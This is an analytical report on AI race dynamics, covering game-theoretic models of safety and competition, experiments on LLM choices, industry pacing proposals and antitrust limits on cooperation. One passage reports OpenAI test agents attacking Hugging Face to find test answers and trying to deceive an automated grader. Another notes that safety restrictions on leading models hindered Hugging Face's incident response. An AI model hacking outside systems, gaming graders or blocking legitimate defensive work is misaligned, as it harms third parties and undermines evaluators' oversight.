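Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it less often, at 22% and 33%.

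Progress relative to the rival best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, while the rival's previous action best predicted the choices of Claude Sonnet 5 and of people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place.

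The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it reconstructed the current state of the race in only 37% of tests and calculated an expected payoff in 17%. The stronger models may do better, but their choices are poor evidence about how human managers would respond to a lead.

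### How much caution a lead can buy

Neither experiment gave anyone a head start, and the evidence for that case is theoretical. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the simplest model. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

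When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead. Let s be the leader's safety and d its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which would then be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e) × s from the leader's success. It therefore stays behind as long as

s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

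The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. With no lead, safety is zero.

Only the gap between the two teams' capabilities matters here, so raising both by the same amount changes nothing. Doubling both capabilities doubles the gap, and the leader's safety with it, until safety reaches its maximum.

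Absolute capability matters again when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to 1. A more capable team is more careful because it can infer from its own capability that it is probably ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster is zero when teams don't know even their own capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows both. When capabilities are public, some leaders can race less hard, but close rivals also learn that they are close and cut safety to compete.

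### When the laggard might still win

In reality a team with a lower score sometimes wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the top scorer's certain victory with a probability of winning that rises with the difference in scores. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small difference matters. When m is very large, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. When m is close to zero, luck decides the race, so teams gain almost nothing by cutting safety and all of them are fully safe.

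With an enmity of 1, the trade-off reduces to a short formula. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to m and to the rival's chance, and it makes a win less valuable. The two effects balance when

safety = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning),

up to a maximum of 1. A team whose rival will probably lose can afford to be careful. The table applies this formula with m = 5, and the last column shows the result if the higher score always wins.

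| Leader's head start | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of avoiding disaster | The same if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 43% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.03 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 85% | 100% |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more careful and the laggard less careful. Luck makes close races safer because neither team can be sure of winning by cutting corners, but it makes lopsided races more dangerous because the careless laggard sometimes wins.

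In the basic version, as in the 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which a failed test by the loser can cause a disaster. Each team's care then also protects its rival's success, which it values less than its own. Safety becomes partly a public good, so both teams provide less of it. If winner and loser affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither team knows its own capability, safety falls by 45%, unless it would otherwise have been at its maximum.

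The 2013 warning about information is also weaker when victory is uncertain. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival's capability is far from one's own outweighs the harm of learning that it is close.

Participants' beliefs about the gap can matter as much as the gap itself. In the 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this and three other historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

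Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the laggard's response depends on how hostile the rivals are. With moderate hostility or a weak laggard, the trailing side adopts a dangerous technology only if it first draws level with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result from the same work, in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

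### Cheaper compute and small advantages

The models above take capability as given. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a co-author's summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model in which competitors buy both performance and safety. This model can be used to study what happens when cheaper compute increases everyone's absolute resources.

When compute gets cheaper, identical competitors become safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that raising spending on both by the same proportion increases safety relative to performance. If safety work takes a growing share of compute as models improve, cheaper compute makes everyone less safe. So in this model, making everyone richer can reduce safety even if no one's relative position changes.

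Safety is highest when one competitor can produce performance much more cheaply than the others. It is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be lower still when one has a small advantage, because laggards may then find it worth giving up safety to catch up. A very large subsidy to a single competitor can therefore raise safety, while a modest one may reduce it. Modest subsidies usually do more good, or less harm, when they go to the leader, because subsidizing a laggard makes the competition closer.

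Subsidizing the more careful competitor is not always best. If its rival is only somewhat less careful, the rival may respond by taking more risk, whereas the careful competitor would respond less to a subsidy for its rival. The case for helping the careful one is clear only when its rival sees almost no danger. According to the summary, subsidies tied to behavior, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work better than changing prices alone.

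The small-lead result conflicts with the other two models, in which evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous, probably because the models represent an advantage differently. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lead is a fixed amount of capability that the leader can give up in exchange for safety. In the compute model, it is a lower cost of buying performance, and every competitor can change how it divides its spending, so the laggard's response can outweigh any additional safety the leader buys. The compute model may fit a developer with slightly cheaper compute better than one that has already finished a stronger model.

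### Why a leader might wait

In the models so far, the race has a finish line and teams choose their level of safety once, but companies earn money throughout and can change speed at any time. After leaders of several AI companies called for pacing in 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two profit-maximizing firms would pace themselves without government intervention.

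At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, which adds to its capability. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits arrives at rate λ. If time is measured in years, a λ of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Racing means developing at speed 1. A firm that paces stays on the threshold by developing at speed g, which creates no risk.

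Before a disaster, a firm earns

profit = exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α is the rate at which its own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance, and their profits then grow in proportion to α − β.

The simplest case has a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms start level on the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the risk λ. If they pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), with no risk. Pacing together thus costs them (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and saves them λ, so it is worthwhile if

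λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different comparison. Suppose it is slightly ahead and on the threshold. If it slows down alone, its rival does not slow in return, so it gives up (1 − g)α in growth. It continues to race as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1.

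| Safety speed g | Only racing is an equilibrium | Either can be | Only pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1.0 | λ above 1.0 |
| 0.8 | λ below 0.2 | λ from 0.2 to 0.4 | λ above 0.4 |

Stronger rivalry (a higher β) lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. With β = 1.5 and g = 0.5, pacing becomes possible at λ = 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the firms have less to lose by slowing down together when each one's progress mostly takes profit from the other. But racing remains an equilibrium up to λ = 1.0, so the outcome depends more on what each firm expects the other to do.

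The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. With g = 0.8, they race when the risk is below 0.2, which is an 18% chance of disaster per year if time is measured in years. A firm that also cared about harm to the public would pace at lower levels of risk.

### What the follower and the leader each do

When one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy has the follower race until it catches up, while the leader waits. Racing raises the follower's profit and adds no risk, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. It also makes waiting more attractive to the leader, because the two firms can start pacing together sooner.

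Whether the leader lets its rival catch up can depend on what it expects the rival to do afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a risk equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9, in which the leader is 0.1 ahead of its rival and on the safety threshold. If the leader expects both firms to pace once the rival catches up, it slows down. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races.

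The size of the lead matters too. While the leader waits, its profit grows at gα − β, which is zero with these numbers. Once the rival catches up, both firms' profits grow at 0.5. A larger lead makes the leader wait longer for this growth. The table uses the same numbers with a constant λ of 0.9.

| Leader's lead | Value of waiting, then pacing together | Value of racing on | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
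| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Wait |
| 0.29 | 0.345 | 0.345 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Race |

A leader more than about 0.29 ahead keeps racing. With a lead of about 0.29, it earns about 2.4 times as much profit as its rival. When λ is above the upper cutoff of 1.0, a leader on the threshold waits however large its lead is.

Restraint also depends on the leader's distance to the threshold. A leader above the threshold cannot remove the danger by pausing, because its existing capability remains risky until safety catches up. If safety is far behind, the pause would be so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. A leader therefore has the most reason to wait when it is close to the threshold and its rival is close behind.

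Absolute capability does not affect the firms' choices here either, because moving both firms and the safety threshold forward by the same amount would multiply all profits by the same number.

### Shared safety research as faster safety

In this model, shared safety research raises g. With a λ of 0.45, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the only equilibrium from racing to pacing. Firms also give up less by pacing, because they can move faster without exceeding the threshold. With a discount rate of 3, raising g increases the value of pacing together from 0.400 to 0.455.

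The same increase in g does not benefit firms that race. Racers that start at the threshold exceed it immediately at any g below 1, and under constant risk they then face the same λ whatever the value of g. A firm therefore has a commercial reason to fund research that raises g if it expects pacing, but not if it expects a race. This suggests that shared research and agreements on restraint support each other, and that a developer's willingness to pay for research may depend on whether it believes its rivals will slow down.

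The benefit is smaller if risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold. Faster safety research then helps racing firms too, because it keeps them closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case even safety progress close to the firms' top speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

The model also assumes that safety advances at speed g at no cost to either firm, so the free-riding problem of the public goods game remains unsolved. The speed g is a fraction of the firms' top speed. If a new technique let both firms develop twice as fast, safety research would also have to move twice as fast to keep g the same. Safety work that also speeds up development could even lower g.

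### Hidden progress

Firms may not see each other's latest AI systems. In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret, build a lead and earn extra profits before its rival responds. When the risk is in the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Suppose again that g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. With a constant λ of 0.9, pacing holds for delays up to about 0.61, or seven months if time is in years. With a λ of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, or one month. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds for any delay, and below the lower one, it fails even with a very short delay.

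Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the delay. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could do this if rivals learned enough from them to know whether Anthropic was holding back.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about transparency because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, and no team can respond afterwards. When firms can observe one another and change speed repeatedly, the same information lets each firm make its restraint depend on the other's. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when developers expect to keep competing for years than when they all believe that one release will decide the race.

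### Why a large lead can have opposite effects

A large lead makes the leader safer in the 2013 model, but it can make the leader less willing to wait in Fudenberg and Koh's. This is because the race in the 2013 model ends with a fixed prize, so a leader with a large margin gains nothing from more speed and can use the surplus for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every advance brings more profit and no final victory secures the lead. A leader that waits lets its rival catch up, and the larger the lead, the longer the leader must wait before the rival can join it in pacing.

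AI development has features of both. Companies earn revenue continuously, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But some executives and governments may believe that the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system will gain a permanent advantage, which is closer to a finish line. A leader's behavior may thus depend on whether it expects such an advantage, and an observer who knows only the size of its lead cannot predict whether it will slow down.

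The models also differ on how dangerous the laggard is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a racing laggard is harmless because only the more advanced firm creates risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a laggard that cuts corners can win and cause the disaster itself. Which model is more accurate depends on the kind of harm. The leader matters most if the danger comes from abilities that no AI system had before, but a hurried laggard can be just as dangerous if the danger comes from careless handling of abilities that several companies already have.

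### A rival that cannot keep up

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, so their model covers a gap in capability but not a gap in compute. The model extends easily to one case of unequal speeds. If Alder leads and is on the safety threshold, and Birch has so little compute that even its top speed is below g, then Birch never catches up and the two firms never reach the stage of pacing together.

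Alder now faces the same decision as it would against a rival that always races. If it slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth and gets no matching restraint in return. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, Alder paces only if λ is at least 1.0, whereas with an equally fast rival it could have paced at λ = 0.5. In this case unequal compute makes the leader harder to restrain, the opposite of what the 2013 model implies about a weak rival.

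Birch can still offer to stop developing if Alder paces. If Birch's top speed is a quarter of Alder's, its progress lowers Alder's profit growth by 0.25, so this promise would reduce the λ that Alder requires from 1.0 to 0.75. Birch would also avoid the risk of disaster, and its profit would shrink at the same rate as in a race because Alder's slower progress would make up for Birch's pause. The promise has little value if Birch is very slow or its products barely compete with Alder's.

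Real followers are probably not this slow. The best open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the closed ones, so their developers are advancing about as fast as the leaders. Part of that speed may come from copying methods that the leaders have already shown to work. If so, followers would slow down when the leaders did, and a leader that paused would lose less of its lead than these theoretical models imply.

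## What AI companies have done

In theory, a leading company could either wait for its rivals or keep racing, so it matters what companies actually do. But their behavior is weak evidence on whether cooperation depends more on a company's total resources or its position relative to rivals, because the developers with the most compute are mostly also the ones in the lead. Only a handful of companies operate at the largest scale, and they publish too little about their spending on shared research for outsiders to calculate their contribution rates.

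The record is still enough to rule out simple patterns, such as the richest companies always sharing the most. Some leading companies have withheld safety evidence, and some small developers have given away useful tools. A few companies have also changed position, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

### Cooperation before the calls to slow down

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on the most advanced ("frontier") models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. They disclosed only the total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the richest founder paid the most. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent the equivalent of the whole fund on compute every two or three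 hours. The Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models, so the absence of small developers does not show they were unwilling to join.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they tested only models already available to the public. Because each company gave about as much as it received and neither revealed an unreleased product, even a company worried about a rival gaining more can accept this kind of exchange.

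Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives the leading company more control over who benefits. It gave selected organizations exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to find security flaws in important software. Members also share technical information and best practices, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Only members can use the model, but anyone who uses the repaired software benefits.

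### From an employees' statement to proposed limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They also said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Of the first 20 signatories listed, eight worked for Anthropic, four for OpenAI or its foundation, four for Google, three for Meta and one for the much smaller Thinking Machines. The list starts with prominent names, so these counts do not show how support varied between companies.

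That month, during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the test's answers and then tried to deceive the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as reasons to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps:

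1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other companies or governments.

Amodei published the essay on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of it within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

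Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected the next day in an essay on the company's website. He agreed that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but disputed the right of a few dominant companies to write the rules and decide how fast the technology advances. He called the arrangement a cartel and compared it to a 1975 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave official status to three bond-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez wants standards based on scientific evidence. He told an investment summit that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate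 on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks began before Amodei's essay. The three companies also plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

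Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee all of this. The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They include all five developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, so wealth alone does not explain who signed.

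On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked other leading developers to join OpenAI in adopting such limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

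The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation and Anthropic's own measures. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, a simple case of conditional cooperation. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but considered loss a poor basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. A lower loss means better prediction, and a capability score combines many tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of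 OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Such a limit favors developers who rely on reinforcement learning over those who spend heavily on pretraining, so rivals with different methods may disagree about what to measure even if both want to slow down. But Kaplan does not appear to be trying to escape limits, since Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests after training, outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

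The table sets these acts beside each company's position. The ranks follow Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, which are uncertain.

| Developer | Compute rank | What it shared, signed or supported | What it withheld, opposed or stayed out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st | Founded the Forum; exchanged tests with Anthropic; published its loss curve; signed the accord | Outside Nvidia's open-source security alliance |
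| Google DeepMind | 2nd | Founded the Forum (as Google); joined the three-company talks; signed the accord | Outside Nvidia's alliance |
| Anthropic | 3rd | Founded the Forum; exchanged tests with OpenAI; admitted METR's evaluators; launched Glasswing; signed the accord | Removed key evidence from METR's report; outside Nvidia's alliance |
| Meta | 4th | Joined the Forum in 2024; signed the accord | Outside the three-company talks |
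| SpaceXAI | 5th | Signed the accord as xAI; its parent, SpaceX, joined Nvidia's alliance | Outside the three-company talks |
| Thinking Machines | Smaller | Joined Nvidia's alliance; its chief scientist signed the employees' statement | Outside the three-company talks |
| Cohere | Smaller | Supported public standards | Opposed an antitrust waiver for the leaders |

The largest companies have the longest lists of actions, but they also receive the most press coverage and invitations. Several of these actions, such as letting evaluators inspect unreleased frontier models, are possible only for companies that have such models.

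### Why leaders might propose limits

Leading companies may simply be able to afford safety work. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is about two days of Anthropic's recent compute spending but a fifth of a $1 billion annual budget. The cost of such an arrangement depends little on a company's size, so absolute resources matter a great deal for evaluation.

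Compute and funding seem to matter less for restraint. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants common standards so that careful developers are not at a competitive disadvantage. It did not argue that it lacked the money to pause. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering documents that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Both explanations concern a company's position relative to its competitors. They are also what the companies chose to tell the public and investors, and neither company has disclosed how much ground it lost.

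A less generous interpretation is that leading companies want to keep their lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies and benefit established ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cites economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture the regulation meant to control them.

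A limit's design determines whether it protects the leader. Suppose Alder has a capability of 100 and Birch has 80, and each would advance by 20 a year without rules.

| Rule | Alder after two years | Birch after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Nobody may exceed 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Everybody may advance by at most 10 a year | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| At most 10 a year, but only above 100 | 120 | 110 | 10 |

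A ceiling on capability restrains the leader first and lets the follower catch up, while a speed limit for everyone keeps the gap the same, which helps the leader if the follower had been closing it. If Birch had been advancing by 30 a year, it would have caught up within two years without rules, but the speed limit would have prevented that.

OpenAI's proposal resembles a ceiling that rises as safeguards improve, so the charge that it protects the leaders' position is weak unless the leaders also decide whose safeguards are adequate. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model helps build its successor also mainly restrains companies at the frontier. Critics have a stronger case against compulsory evaluators, which cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and against a standards body run by three leaders, which gives its founders influence over rules that others may have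 to follow.

Leading developers may also see the danger sooner. In that case resources matter indirectly, by letting a developer reach dangerous abilities first. The Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model at one of the richest laboratories, and Amodei's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes largely from inside such companies. Employees at several competing companies signed the July statement, which fits this explanation better than a plan to protect one company's lead. But many of them probably own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest too.

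Anthropic's behavior before and after it grew allows a rough comparison. It had argued for regulation since 2023, when it was much smaller, so its support for safety rules does not depend entirely on wealth or rank. Its willingness to slow down did change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival also slowed. By November the company had delayed a training run on its own. In the meantime its revenue had grown and it had moved ahead of OpenAI, but the Hugging Face attack had also occurred and Anthropic had listed its shares, so the change is consistent with all the explanations above.

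Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date of the delayed run. Tech Trenches notes that the company's October offering documents already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did move the date, but this does not show that the delay was costly. The company released two new models in the ten days before its share listing, and its share price rose, partly for unrelated reasons, on the day it announced the delay.

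In the second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. He also argued that a leader can pull rivals towards better practices more strongly than a follower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote. So setting an example is a weak reason for insisting on the lead.

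### Leaders that withhold and smaller developers that share

Anthropic gave METR broad access, then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

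This resembles the earlier example in which a laboratory stops sharing because its rival gains know-how as well as safety. The redactions show that Anthropic, despite its wealth, cared about its rivals' progress, but they do not show whether its reason was profit or safety. A company concerned only about public safety might remove the same passages, because faster progress by careless rivals would also increase the danger.

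In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published aggregate figures on how much research its AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These figures help outsiders judge risk and give competitors little to copy.

Smaller developers have shared too. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that the 37 founding members include two smaller model developers, Thinking Machines and Reflection, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The alliance also has rich members, including Nvidia and Microsoft, so its membership doesn't simply show that poorer companies share more. Many members sell products that benefit from freely available AI models, so they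 can profit from what they share.

Its launch followed the attack on Hugging Face, when safety restrictions on the leading American models got in the way of the company's investigation. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a free model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, and used it to analyze more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. In that emergency, the weaker developer's free model was more useful than the leading American ones.

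Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that releasing models for free can also spread dangerous abilities, and that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. A developer may therefore share its models freely but test them carelessly, so a single score for cooperation would be misleading.

Some smaller developers may cooperate less because they doubt the risk, though Gomez affirms the risk and objects to exclusion. Where doubt is the obstacle, shared evidence may help more than money. The New Indian Express describes a game-theoretic paper in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up. This ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it loses access to chips. If the model is right, a leader that wants followers to show restraint has a selfish reason to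 share evidence of dangerous incidents, including evidence that would embarrass it.

Ownership ties complicate these rivalries. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. In the earlier example, a laboratory funded shared research only if k, its dislike of a rival's gain, was below 0.23. Suppose Microsoft's k would otherwise be 0.40. Because Microsoft receives 0.27 of OpenAI's gain through its stake, its effective k falls to 0.13, and it would contribute even though the gap between the two companies has not changed.

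### Antitrust law as a separate obstacle

US competition law can stop willing companies from cooperating, whatever their resources. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead's analysis implies that the legal risk varies greatly between forms of safety cooperation.

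| What companies do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Test models together or share research | Can qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages |
| Exchange warnings about hacking threats | A 2015 law exempts cybersecurity information, but its reach over AI safety research is uncertain |
| Agree to pause or slow development | The research act excludes agreements that restrict output, and a court might condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits |
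| Slow down alone | Section 1 does not apply without an agreement |

Joint testing carries much less legal risk than a joint slowdown, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree in September. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety, while Anthropic's Amodei asked for one to discuss limits on the pace of development. Pachocki's plan for each laboratory to adopt the common limits individually may also reduce the legal risk, though a court could still infer an agreement from a coordinated exchange of promises.

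The legal uncertainty may already have limited what companies do. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Felstead also cites OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and will help it instead. Keeping this promise might break the law, because the rival would have to consent to the help, which would create an agreement.

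The US government has given companies little guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their antitrust guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into possible new ones in February 2026 and took comments until May, but AI Central found no replacement when it reviewed the law that summer. In September, Deccan Chronicle reported that regulators were skeptical of an exemption for AI companies.

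Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, reportedly as part of a defense bill (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Such an exemption would protect the sharing of warnings but not an agreement to slow down. Critics oppose a broader exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

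Antitrust law also treats companies differently according to their size, which could make leaders look less cooperative than they are. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. A rule that protected ventures below such a threshold would cover two small developers working together but probably not the three leaders. The leaders might then share less with one another for legal reasons, even if they were willing to cooperate.

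### Joint research in other industries

For decades, companies in other industries have formed research joint ventures, in which they share a project's cost and results. In *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVs*, Lars-Hendrik Röller, Ralph Siebert and Mihkel Tombak (2007) found, using American data, that firms of similar size were more likely to form these ventures together. They argue that a large firm has little reason to help a smaller competitor become more efficient.

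The logic appears in an invented example with two competing firms that choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output. Each firm's profit before research costs is then

profit = ((100 − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost) / 3)².

A research project costs 200 and lowers unit costs by 10. The firms can work separately, or they can share the cost and both use the result. The table shows profits after paying for research.

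| Unit costs before research | If they do not share | If they share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | Both do the research and earn 511 each | Both earn 611 |
| 20 and 40 | Only the larger firm does it; they earn 1,400 and 100 | They earn 1,244 and 178 |

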